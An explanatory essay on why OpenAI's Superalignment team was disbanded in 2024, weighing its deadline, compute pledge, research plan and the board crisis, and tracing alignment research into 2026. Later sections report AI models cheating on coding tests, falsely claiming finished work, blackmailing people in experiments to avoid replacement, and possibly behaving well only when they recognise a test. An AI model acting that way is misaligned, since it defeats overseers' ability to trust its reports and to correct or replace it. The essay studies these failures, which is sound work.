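# Why OpenAI's Superalignment effort ended: the deadline, the research plan, commercial pressure or the board crisis

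## The 2023 pledge, the team and its end

Superalignment was a research programme at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, to find ways for people to keep control of AI systems far more capable than they are. OpenAI launched it on 5 July 2023, gave it four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The programme's core team lasted about ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in mid-May 2024, and within days OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded the team. Former staff and OpenAI's management have given different explanations for why it was disbanded, and which one is right matters to anyone who wants to set up a similar team.

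### The problem the team took on

In AI research, alignment means making a system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It is narrower than safety in general, since a criminal could use a perfectly obedient system to do harm. Leike made this distinction in Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), which appeared on a podcast about AI risk three weeks after the launch. He said that preventing misuse was a matter for governance, and that society needed some process for choosing the values an AI should serve. His team would work on the technical problem of how to align one system with one set of human values.

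Superintelligence means AI much more capable than humans across most intellectual tasks. Leike pictured a machine vastly smarter than a person that could also think much faster and work alongside many copies of itself. In the launch announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), he and Sutskever said they focused on superintelligence rather than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person, because they were unsure how fast the technology would develop and wanted to aim at the harder case. They thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction.

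Their case for a new team rested on a weakness in the main method OpenAI already used to align its models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the team's first major paper, called this very effective as long as the raters can tell good behaviour from bad. It gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human rater cannot reliably judge whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model is answering questions about it honestly. Because training relies only on the ratings, it can reward flaws that the rater misses.

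Leike also worried that if AI systems did as much research as millions of people, nobody could look at all of it, let alone give detailed feedback. In a footnote to the announcement, he and Sutskever listed two other assumptions that might stop holding. One is that a model that behaves well in training will keep doing so in use. The other is that models cannot detect and undermine their supervision during training.

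The team became more cautious in stating this claim. In July, Leike and Sutskever wrote that current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". In December, Burns and colleagues reported an experiment in which they trained strong models on error-ridden labels from much weaker models, as a stand-in for humans supervising superhuman AI. The strong models outperformed the weaker models but, without extra techniques, did much worse than when trained on correct labels. The researchers concluded that methods like RLHF "may scale poorly" without further work. The December wording is better supported, although the experiment was still only an analogy because there was no superhuman model to test.

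### What OpenAI promised

The stated goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Leike told Filan the deadline was mid-2027. The team planned to first build an AI system that could do alignment research at roughly human level, then use it to work on aligning superintelligence.

To support this goal, OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing capacity, mainly specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. In a post at the time, which appears in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike wrote that 20% of compute "is not a small amount".

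The pledge covered a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so chips bought afterwards did not increase the amount promised. For a company buying chips quickly, that amount would soon be much less than a fifth of the total. The announcement also set no timetable for handing over the compute within the four years.

The pledge also did not clearly name the team as the recipient. Leike and Sutskever assigned the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, called the new team the company's "chief basic research bet" on that problem, and expected many other teams to contribute. On a strict reading of the pledge, OpenAI could close the team and still be obliged to provide the compute. But in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a report for Fortune, Kahn (2024) treated the 20% as promised to the team. So did half a dozen people familiar with the team's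 work, who told Kahn that the team never received anything close to that share.

Leike and Sutskever called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and wrote that they were "not guaranteed to succeed". They were still optimistic because many ideas had shown promise in early experiments, measures of progress were improving, and researchers could study many of the problems on existing models.

They also said, though only in a footnote, that a solution had to include evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved. Even a method that worked would not have met this standard if most experts still doubted it. If the team could not reach very high confidence, Leike and Sutskever hoped that its findings would at least help OpenAI and the wider field to plan. When Filan asked what would happen if the four years ran out with the work unfinished, Leike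 replied, "We have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal."

### Who was on the team

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist, and the announcement described superintelligence alignment as his new core research focus. Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, had worked for four years at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, before joining in early 2021.

The group they led was partly new. OpenAI already had an alignment team, and Leike told Filan that it had two parts in 2022. "Practical alignment" worked on the company's most capable models, above all GPT-4, while "scalable alignment" worked on problems that had not yet arisen. ChatGPT's success then turned the practical work into a large product effort, which Leike estimated at more than a hundred people across many other teams. The scalable alignment part became Superalignment. Most of the old alignment team joined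 it, according to AIwire, and Leike and Sutskever set out to recruit machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment.

The new team did not take over OpenAI's other safety work, which included making ChatGPT safer and dealing with misuse, disinformation and bias. Closing the Superalignment team in 2024 therefore did not by itself end that work.

### From launch to closure

The main events fit into less than a year.

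- 5 July 2023: OpenAI announced the team and the pledge.
- 17 November 2023: The board of the non-profit that governs OpenAI removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. In its statement, published by OpenAI (2023), the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever was one of the directors who voted for the removal.
- 29 November 2023: Altman formally returned with a new initial board, as Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*, reported. Staff and investors had rebelled against the firing. Sutskever lost his board seat, and Altman told employees in a message published by OpenAI that the two were still discussing how Sutskever could continue to work there.
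- 14 December 2023: The team released the paper by Burns and colleagues, which OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) introduced to a general audience as a new research direction. On the same day the company launched a $10 million grants programme for outside researchers, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, non-profits and individuals, and a one-year fellowship worth $150,000 to graduate students.
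- 14 May 2024: OpenAI (2024) announced that Sutskever was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki, its director of research, would replace him as chief scientist. Leike resigned within hours.
- 17 May 2024: Leike published his reasons for leaving, and OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded the team. About 25 people remained on it, by Kahn's count, and the company moved them to other groups.

Accounts differ on when Leike resigned. Kahn dated the resignation to Friday 17 May, but *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024), written on Wednesday 15 May, quoted Leike's post from the day before, which said "I resigned." The confusion most likely arose because Leike did not explain his decision until Friday. In that Friday post, reproduced in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, he gave 16 May as his last day at the company.

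The other discrepancy, over when the team's dissolution began, matters more. According to Kahn, the leaders left and the company then told the remaining staff that the team was finished. OpenAI told reporters that it had begun to dissolve the group "weeks ago", before either man resigned, as both AFP and Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) recorded. Both versions can be true if managers moved people out gradually and gave formal notice only after the resignations. But Kahn's version suggests that the team collapsed because its leaders left, while OpenAI's suggests that the company was already taking the team apart when they resigned.

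The dissolution has no exact starting date, so the safest day to count to is its public confirmation on 17 May 2024, 317 days after the launch on 5 July 2023. The team therefore existed for about 22% of its four-year term (1,461 days), or somewhat less if the dissolution began when OpenAI said it did. It also ended more than a year before the first checkpoint Leike had described to Filan, which was to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align an automated researcher.

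The deadline itself falls on 5 July 2027. In December 2026 it is still seven months away.

### Two things that "failure" can mean

People often say that Superalignment failed. They may mean that OpenAI closed the team early, which is certain, or that the team could not have solved the problem in four years, which was never tested because the team did not get four years.

Why OpenAI closed the team and whether the team would have reached its goal are separate questions that need different evidence. Explaining the closure requires knowing what the people who made the decision knew and wanted, who controlled the chips and the staff, and in what order things happened. Judging the team's prospects requires knowing how hard the problem is, how sound the plan was, and how far others have since got with similar methods. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, because a company can shut down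 a promising project or keep a hopeless one going for years.

Four explanations compete, and OpenAI has an account of its own.

- The fixed deadline was the flaw, because nobody can sensibly put a completion date on a research problem when the form of the solution is still unknown.
- The research plan was unsound, because an AI system clever enough to do alignment research might already be dangerous, so that its makers would have to solve much of the problem before they could use it.
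- Commercial priorities starved the team, a view that draws on Leike's complaint, reported by Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, that safety had "taken a backseat" at the company.
- The board crisis of November 2023 ended it, because the failed attempt to remove Altman cost the team Sutskever, its internal sponsor, meaning a senior person with the standing to win resources for it.
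- OpenAI's own account is that it reorganised the work, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) carried the company's statement that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research.

These explanations do not all answer the same question. The objections to the deadline and the plan are about the research, so they mainly concern whether the team would have succeeded. They explain the closure only if somebody at OpenAI shared them and acted on them. Commercial pressure and the board crisis could explain the closure even if the research was going well, though a shortage of compute would also have hurt the team's chances of success. OpenAI's account disputes that the effort ended with the team, which the other four explanations tend to assume.

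## The case against the four-year deadline

The main argument against the deadline is that in July 2023 nobody knew what a solution to superintelligence alignment would look like, so nobody could estimate how long it would take to find one. With the date four years away, nobody could say during the first year that the work was failing. The distant date also let OpenAI put off providing the resources it had promised, quarter after quarter, without clearly breaking its word. On this view, OpenAI should have funded alignment research as permanent work with short-term goals and no announced completion date.

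Few people have made the case against Superalignment's four-year deadline, and nobody seems to have argued it at length. The bluntest version was a Twitter post by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. He wrote that one cannot just solve the alignment problem, "let alone do it in 4 years", and compared it to the safety of turbojets, cars and rockets, which engineers keep refining and never finish. If that comparison holds, his objection applies to any deadline for solving alignment, not just a four-year one.

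Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, asked Leike on Twitter how he would tell if the team was failing or moving too slowly. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) reproduced the exchange in his blog post *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* and complained that OpenAI had not explained what it would do if the effort failed. He was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the research plan but liked the deadline. He wrote that if the work took six years, the ambitious date might have kept it from taking seven.

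### How Leike defended the date

Leike explained the choice in Filan's interview for the podcast AXRP and in another that summer with Rob Wiblin (2023) of the 80,000 Hours podcast. When one of Wiblin's listeners asked whether Leike expected AGI to arrive in four years, he replied that nobody knew how much time there was, but that many people at OpenAI thought AI could become far more capable within a few years, and they wanted a solution before anyone needed it. He called four years a "middle ground" between that uncertainty and a deadline the team thought it could meet. "I'd rather have alignment be solved too soon," he wrote in a Twitter thread that Mowshowitz quoted.

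This answers part of the objection. Leike based the deadline on when people might need a solution, which makes sense even if nobody can say how long the research will take. A fifteen-year research programme is not much use if superintelligence could arrive within the decade. But his answer gives no particular reason to think four years would be enough.

Leike also gave no odds of meeting the deadline. He told Filan that some version of the plan had an 85% chance of succeeding, up from his estimate of about 60% a year earlier. Filan had just mentioned a play-money prediction market that put success at 15%. Leike pointed out that the market was about success within four years, which "could be a much harder question" than whether the plan would work at all. His 85% had no time limit, so it doesn't show confidence in the deadline. His reasons for optimism were also general. For example, language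 models already understood a lot about what people want, and RLHF had worked much better than he expected.

When Filan asked where the team should be after two years, Leike worked backwards from the end date. By mid-2026, the team would want to be mostly done with the automated alignment researcher, the AI system that was supposed to do most of the remaining work. By mid-2025, it would want to know which techniques could align that system and to have broken the problem down until what remained was overwhelmingly engineering. That left about two years for the research. Because Leike derived these milestones from the deadline, they are no better supported than the deadline.

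They also depended on other people building a model clever enough to serve as an automated alignment researcher. Leike said he was not working on that part because plenty of others were. His team had already tried using GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to help with its research and found it "just not very useful". He told Filan that if progress stalled and no suitable model appeared by 2027, the project would take longer "for the best reasons", since superintelligence would also be further off. If AI advanced faster than expected, the team would have to change its plans. As Leike explained it, the deadline was meant to move with the technology, although the announcement gave a fixed number of years.

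The deadline did not tie the team to a method either. OpenAI wrote in the announcement that it expected its research priorities to "evolve substantially" and that it would probably add entirely new areas. Leike told Wiblin that the general approach would change over the four years and that the team might give up on some lines of work. This explicit permission to change course counts against the objection that a deadline forces researchers to commit too early.

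Leike had less to say about what would happen if the team missed the date. He had promised to tell the public, and he told Wiblin that the team would also publish everything it had tried, with the results, and use that evidence to argue that all the leading AI companies should put more resources into alignment and slow capabilities work. OpenAI's board would decide whether to deploy a model anyway. When Filan summed up the plan as telling people and then working out what to do next, Leike conceded that this was "a pretty high-level answer". Mowshowitz's complaint was fair, because Leike knew what he would argue for but OpenAI had not committed to doing any of it.

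### What research on goals suggests

Psychological research on goals makes a better case against the deadline than LeCun's post does. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed 35 years of this research in *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (2002). People with specific, difficult goals consistently did better than people told to do their best, as long as they were committed to the goal and got feedback on their progress. This supports Leike's choice of an ambitious target, but the benefit was smaller on complex tasks. When people still had to learn a task, a hard performance target sometimes made them do worse than having no specific target, and a goal of finding good strategies worked better.

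In one experiment they described, Latham and Gerard Seijts had students make toys in a business game, paid them by the piece, and kept changing the prices without warning. Students with only a distant, difficult profit goal earned less than students who were trying to do their best. Students who had nearer goals as well as the distant one earned the most. A short game is very different from a four-year research programme, but the Superalignment team also had a hard and distant goal, in a field where conditions kept changing, and its first milestone was two years away.

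The best-known attack on targets is *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), in which Lisa Ordóñez, Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues argued that managers set far too many targets, which can lead people to neglect whatever the targets leave out, take bigger risks and cheat. One of their examples is the Ford Pinto. Ford wanted a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and was on sale by 1970, and in the rush managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed. Locke and Latham replied the same year that their critics relied too much on anecdotes.

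The Pinto story suggests that, if the team had survived, it might have convinced itself in early 2027, as the deadline approached, that alignment was solved. Leike seems to have anticipated this risk. He told Wiblin that it is very easy to convince yourself you have done a good job at something you care about, which is why outside experts and auditors would have to agree. But this kind of damage happens when a deadline is close, and the team never got close to its deadline, so *Goals Gone Wild* does little to explain what happened in 2024.

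The need for feedback is a bigger problem. Leike answered Yudkowsky's question by saying the team would measure progress on separate parts of its research, see how well the alignment of GPT-5 (OpenAI's next major model) went, and monitor how quickly AI was advancing. The team had some good measures of its research progress. For instance, researchers could plant a subtle bug in code and compare how often people found it with and without an AI assistant. If better assistants led people to find more bugs, the team was getting better at supervising AI on tasks that people can't judge unaided.

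None of these measures would show how close the team was to aligning a superintelligence. Leike told Wiblin that they were helpful for local improvements but would not take the team all the way. Using GPT-5 as a test was more controversial. Mowshowitz called it "fatal" to judge progress on superintelligence by the alignment of current models, because a method might work on GPT-5 but fail on a smarter model, or fail on GPT-5 only because GPT-5 was not clever enough to make it work. Leike granted the second possibility, but thought that a team would struggle to claim progress if it could show none on real models. The test came too late to matter in any case, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than a year after it had closed the team.

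The psychological research suggests that a distant deadline works badly without nearer ones, and the team had no public milestone before mid-2025. The research gives little reason to think that an ambitious deadline was harmful in itself.

### Whether the deadline led to the closure

OpenAI closed the team more than three years before the deadline and about a year before Leike's first milestone, so a missed date cannot explain the closure. Neither Leike nor OpenAI blamed the deadline, and OpenAI has also closed teams that had no deadline. If the deadline contributed to the closure, it did so indirectly.

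The deadline most plausibly contributed to the effort's end through its effect on computing power. The 20% pledge set no timetable. A source told Fortune that, on one reading, OpenAI could provide 1% or 2% for three years and most of the 20% in the fourth. But the company reassessed its actual compute budget every quarter. Managers could give the team very little in any quarter and still maintain that the pledge stood, because they had years left to keep it. If OpenAI had promised a set amount per quarter, a shortfall would have been obvious within three months.

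Leike's own plan also made it natural to leave most of the compute until later. He told Filan that the team still had a lot of work to do to figure out how to use it well. The team would need the most compute once it had an automated researcher to run, which on his schedule meant 2026 or later. So a manager who wanted the chips for something else in early 2024 could reasonably have argued that the team should wait. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI made this argument, though. The company could also have removed the problem by publishing a delivery schedule and keeping the four-year goal.

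The team may also have had too little to show when it competed for resources. About two weeks after the launch, Leike told Wiblin that the team would not focus on publishing papers. He also said that a paper on generalisation, meaning how models extend what they learn from easy problems to hard ones, would probably be out in two or three months. Burns and colleagues released it in mid-December, about five months later. Such delays are ordinary in research, but the paper was also the team's main published result when the company closed the team. With nothing else due until 2025, the leaders had no run of completed goals to point to. It is only a guess that this hurt them, because nobody involved has said publicly that managers found the research too slow.

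The deadline could also have made a shortage of compute harder for the leaders to accept. A shortage slows any team, but one that has promised a result in four years and spends the first year short of chips has lost a quarter of its time, and its leaders will have to explain the failure in public. Leike had told Filan that "we are accountable to that goal". This commitment might have made him quicker to resign, but he did not give it as a reason.

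Still, the date and the percentage gave outsiders something to hold OpenAI to. If the company had only promised to invest heavily in alignment for as long as necessary, journalists would have had no specific commitment to compare with what the team received. Managers could have withheld resources from the team just as easily, and fewer people would have noticed.

### The dates OpenAI set in 2025

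OpenAI continued to set research goals with deadlines. In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Altman and Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, announced two. The Information (2025) reported them as very specific predictions by Pachocki: AI that could work at the level of a research intern by September 2026, and systems capable of more advanced AI research by March 2028. Altman said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used for AI. He also said that OpenAI might "totally fail" but thought the public should know its goals.

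The later target was still vague. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025), Altman said the goal was to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means". The intern goal became more concrete as its date approached. By March 2026, it meant a system that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days, according to Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (MIT Technology Review, 2026). In July, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that for most tasks he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern.

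OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September 2026 that the company had met the first goal, an AI research intern. It defined this as AI that can do clearly specified research work under a person's direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. That matches the description from March, so OpenAI does not seem to have made the goal easier at the last minute.

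Most of the figures that OpenAI published are about how much its researchers used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence:

- By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been lower than the humans'.
- The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000.
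- The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's supply of compute had also grown a lot.

These are signs of heavy use, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether the system meets the definition. OpenAI also reported that agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and the definition refers to longer tasks of a few days. Agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI called its measurements preliminary and never stated what success rate would meet the goal. Still, the definition requires only well-defined tasks under human direction, so the need for steering does not contradict the claim.

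This is good evidence against the idea that deadlines don't suit research. OpenAI set a public date for a research result, admitted that it might fail, and announced success 313 days later. The Superalignment team existed for about as long without reaching its first milestone. The intern was also a step towards the 2028 goal, so OpenAI had paired a distant target with a near one, much as the most successful students in Latham and Seijts's study had.

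But the two projects differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show how much the length of the deadline mattered. Researchers can find out whether an intern is useful by giving it work, whereas a model that seems aligned may be behaving well only while people are watching. OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met the intern goal, while Superalignment had to convince the wider research community. Automated research was also central to OpenAI's plans in 2026, so the intern project didn't need a deadline to get chips. Heaven called automated research the company's "North Star", and researchers across the organisation were using the agents every day.

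Meeting a date for capabilities is also weak evidence that OpenAI could have met one for alignment. As Fortune (2026) noted, the company admitted in the same post that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors. OpenAI added that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace.

The 2028 date does count against the specific deadline that Leike and Sutskever chose. Their plan needed an automated researcher well before their July 2027 deadline. OpenAI now aims to have one in March 2028, about eight months too late, and says such a system could also do alignment research. The two targets may not require exactly the same abilities, and Leike had allowed for the models arriving late. But if OpenAI's current schedule is right, even a fully funded team would probably have reached its deadline before it had the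 automated researcher its plan depended on.

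## The case against automating alignment research

Even if OpenAI had built the automated alignment researcher on time, the plan might not have worked. Some critics think that an AI able to solve alignment would be too dangerous to use until somebody had already solved it. Others think that even an AI with no hidden aims could produce alignment research that looks convincing but is wrong. If either group is right, more time and chips would probably not have been enough for the Superalignment team to succeed.

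### The plan step by step

The plan that OpenAI described in the launch announcement had four steps:

1. Train the automated researcher on work that people struggle to judge. The team wanted to use scalable oversight, in which AI helps people evaluate other AI, for example by pointing out errors in its answers. It also wanted to understand generalisation well enough to control how a model trained on tasks people can check behaves on tasks they can't.
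2. Check the resulting model. Automated searches would look for situations in which it behaves badly and for signs of trouble in its internal workings.
3. Test the methods themselves by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that the checks catch the worst problems.
4. Run the automated researcher on vast amounts of compute and use it to align more capable systems, one generation after another.

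Leike had defended this approach in a 2022 essay, which Mowshowitz went through point by point. Leike's main argument was that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it, and he gave sport, consumer products and academic research as examples. If so, people could supervise an AI researcher about as capable as they are. Leike also thought the system would not have to be perfectly aligned to be useful. He told Wiblin that people might never need to align a superintelligence themselves, because they only had to solve the much easier problem of aligning the next generation of models.

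Mowshowitz replied that it doesn't help if evaluation is easy most of the time, because if people can easily judge 90% of an AI's work, deception and serious errors will turn up in the other 10%. He also pointed out that a human-level alignment researcher would be able to do capabilities research, so the plan for making AGI safe began with building something very like AGI. Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, summed up the plan as "build AGI in 4 years and then tell it to solve alignment."

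Leike accepted that alignment and machine learning research overlapped. He expected people to automate machine learning research as soon as they could, whatever the alignment team did. OpenAI's automated research intern suggests that he was right, but it doesn't show that anyone could trust an automated researcher with alignment.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Mowshowitz wrote that if he had to follow this kind of plan, he would start by trying to get a less capable system to align a more capable one. The team did something similar in the December 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues, using a small model in place of the human supervisor.

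They first trained the small, weak model on correct answers and measured how well it did. The weak model then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers trained a large, strong model on those labels. They called this model the student. Finally, they trained the same strong model on correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect supervision, which they called the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the weak model and the ceiling that the student covers:

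PGR = (student − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of the questions right, the strong ceiling is 80% and the student gets 70%. The student has closed 10 points of a 20-point gap, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that does no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had learned from correct answers scores 1.

A large student model can outperform its weaker teacher because it has already learned a great deal from its training text. If it can write complicated code, it can probably also assess, to some extent, whether the code does what the user asked. The teacher's weak labels may only need to show which task people want done.

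The results varied a lot between tasks. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model roughly as capable as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the weaker model's labels. But it usually recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which ChatGPT answers people would prefer. That task is the closest to real alignment work, because RLHF relies on such predictions.

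Burns and colleagues also tried a small version of the plan's fourth step. On chess puzzles, very weak supervisors taught much stronger models almost nothing. The researchers got better results by adding two models of intermediate size, so that each model supervised one only somewhat stronger than itself. This method helped only a little on the language questions and not at all on predicting preferences.

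Supervising a superhuman model could be harder than the experiment. Such a model will probably be very good at predicting human behaviour, so it may copy its supervisors' mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. GPT-4's training data also included plenty of text by people who were good at the tasks, whereas nobody has written examples of superhuman work. The researchers called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend using them yet. The paper gave researchers a way to measure progress that they still use in 2026, but its results were too mixed to show that the plan would work.

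### An AI clever enough to help

Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, think the plan is circular. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an AI of human ability could not solve alignment and, if it were honest, would admit it. Solving the problem, they say, would take an AI smarter than humanity's greatest geniuses, but people should not build such an AI, and could not trust its answers, until they had solved alignment.

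The case against automating alignment research depends on whether alignment needs superhuman genius or just a very large amount of competent research. In a 2026 essay, *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argued that if humans can work out how to align superintelligence, so can a human-level automated researcher. A company could run thousands of copies, which together could get far more done than any person without being smarter than the best human. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the plan is circular if the problem is beyond human ability, or if even a human-level AI would already be untrustworthy, but nobody knows whether either is true.

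Another weakness of the plan is that alignment could be lost as each generation of AI systems passes it to the next. Mowshowitz compared this to a game of telephone, in which a message becomes garbled as players whisper it along a line. If each handover had a 98% chance of preserving alignment and no generation repaired earlier faults, alignment would have about an 82% chance of surviving ten handovers and about a 36% chance of surviving fifty. Defenders of the plan reply that more capable AI systems can also put more work into overseeing their successors. Mowshowitz did not see how alignment lost at one stage could be recovered later.

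Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, agreed with parts of both positions. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduced, he said it was very plausible that people could get huge amounts of research out of AI before it posed a significant risk of taking control. But he thought the main proposals for scalable oversight were unlikely to keep working indefinitely without major conceptual progress. On his view, the plan could have produced a lot of useful research without solving the team's problem.

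### Convincing but wrong safety assessments

A more recent objection doesn't depend on the AI being hostile or exceptionally intelligent. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute assume that the AI agents doing the research are not secretly pursuing aims of their own ("scheming"). They argue that the plan could still lead a company to release a dangerous model by mistake.

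Before a company deploys a new model, somebody needs to estimate how likely it is to be scheming. Bowkis and colleagues call this estimate an overall safety assessment, and their argument starts with the need for automated alignment research to produce it. If the assessment looks good enough, the company adds the new model to its research workforce and uses it to help assess its successor.

The assessment involves fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Writing code for an experiment is a crisp task because people can check whether the code works, but deciding what the experiment shows about a model's future behaviour is fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but human judgement is systematically wrong on others. Bowkis and colleagues think two of these hard tasks matter most.

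One difficulty is interpreting safety tests. Researchers can't safely test whether a powerful model would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can infer from the results about the powerful model.

Combining the evidence is also difficult. If ten tests would each miss a scheming model half the time, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, the chance could be as high as one in two. An overall assessment that treated the tests as independent could therefore be far too confident, even if it judged each test correctly.

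Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why people may find it harder to spot them in AI research:

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.
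- Copies of one model share the same training, so they are likely to share the same blind spots.
- Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to rush, and links between errors become harder to see.
- Aligning a superintelligence might eventually require arguments that no human can follow.

In most sciences, researchers eventually find such errors. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. In alignment, the correction might come only after a company had deployed a dangerous model, so the agents would have to get these judgements right the first time.

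The Superalignment team's two training methods, generalisation and scalable oversight, are still the leading candidates for teaching agents to do tasks that people can't judge, but Bowkis and colleagues find gaps in both. Researchers who rely on generalisation train agents on tasks people can check and hope that the skill carries over to the rest. They can't confirm that it has, because they would need to check the tasks that people can't judge. Scalable oversight can split a hard judgement into easier ones, but some of these may still be hard, and existing methods have no good way to combine them when their errors are linked.

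Good evidence already shows that AI agents produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7, given impossible coding tasks, tried to cheat 45% of the time, while GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. The evidence that reviewers will miss such errors is weaker, because people can still catch many of them fairly easily. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing this by having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another tries to find them. Their argument shows that the plan has a serious unsolved problem, but it doesn't show that the plan cannot work.

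### Leike's case for optimism

Leike, who had moved to Anthropic, published *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026, four months before this objection appeared. He was more optimistic about alignment than ever. In early 2025 he had been nervous because models trained heavily with reinforcement learning were lying, cheating on coding tests and, in experiments, blackmailing people to avoid being replaced. Later models behaved much better.

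He based this mainly on automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another AI judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than Anthropic's models from May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. Fairly simple training changes had almost eliminated one group of failures, in which models misbehaved while acting as agents.

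The models may have learned to recognise tests and behave well only during them. Leike wrote that Anthropic had found training data that made Opus 4.5 much better at noticing tests, and had removed it. Afterwards, the model noticed tests less often and behaved better. He concluded that test awareness had some effect but explained little of the improvement, though he could not say whether the same was true of other companies' models.

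Leike also argued that the automated researcher was close. Claude was already writing almost all of the research code at Anthropic, and it had passed the interview the alignment team uses to test whether people can come up with research ideas. He expected the rest of the transition to be gradual, so researchers could improve their safeguards as the models improved. They would be able to understand a human-level automated researcher's work because it would be in their own field.

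But Leike admitted that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", since they could read and understand what the models produced. Anthropic had spent much of 2025 trying to improve its models on hard fuzzy tasks and had made little progress, and he did not know why. He thought researchers could work around this by turning many alignment questions into scores such as PGR, and having models try large numbers of ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments many times.

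The objection from Bowkis and colleagues applies to these workarounds too. Somebody still has to judge whether a score measures the right thing, and repeating an experiment doesn't help if every repeat contains the same mistake. A reader who replied to *Alignment is not solved* added that even crisp tasks require many small judgements. An agent writing a large program makes dozens of them, so people can't separate out the fuzzy parts and check those. Leike had good evidence that companies can correct bad behaviour when they recognise it, but much less about behaviour that nobody can recognise.

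Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a similar distinction. He told the newsletter Transformer, in *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that basic scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment cannot be solved once and for all. Human values differ and change over time, partly because of AI, and no general procedure can guarantee that a model will behave well in every situation. The argument resembles LeCun's comparison with jet engines. It is a fair criticism of the team's promise to solve the problem, but a weak reason not to automate the research, because automated researchers could also help with work that never ends.

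### Two tests of automated researchers

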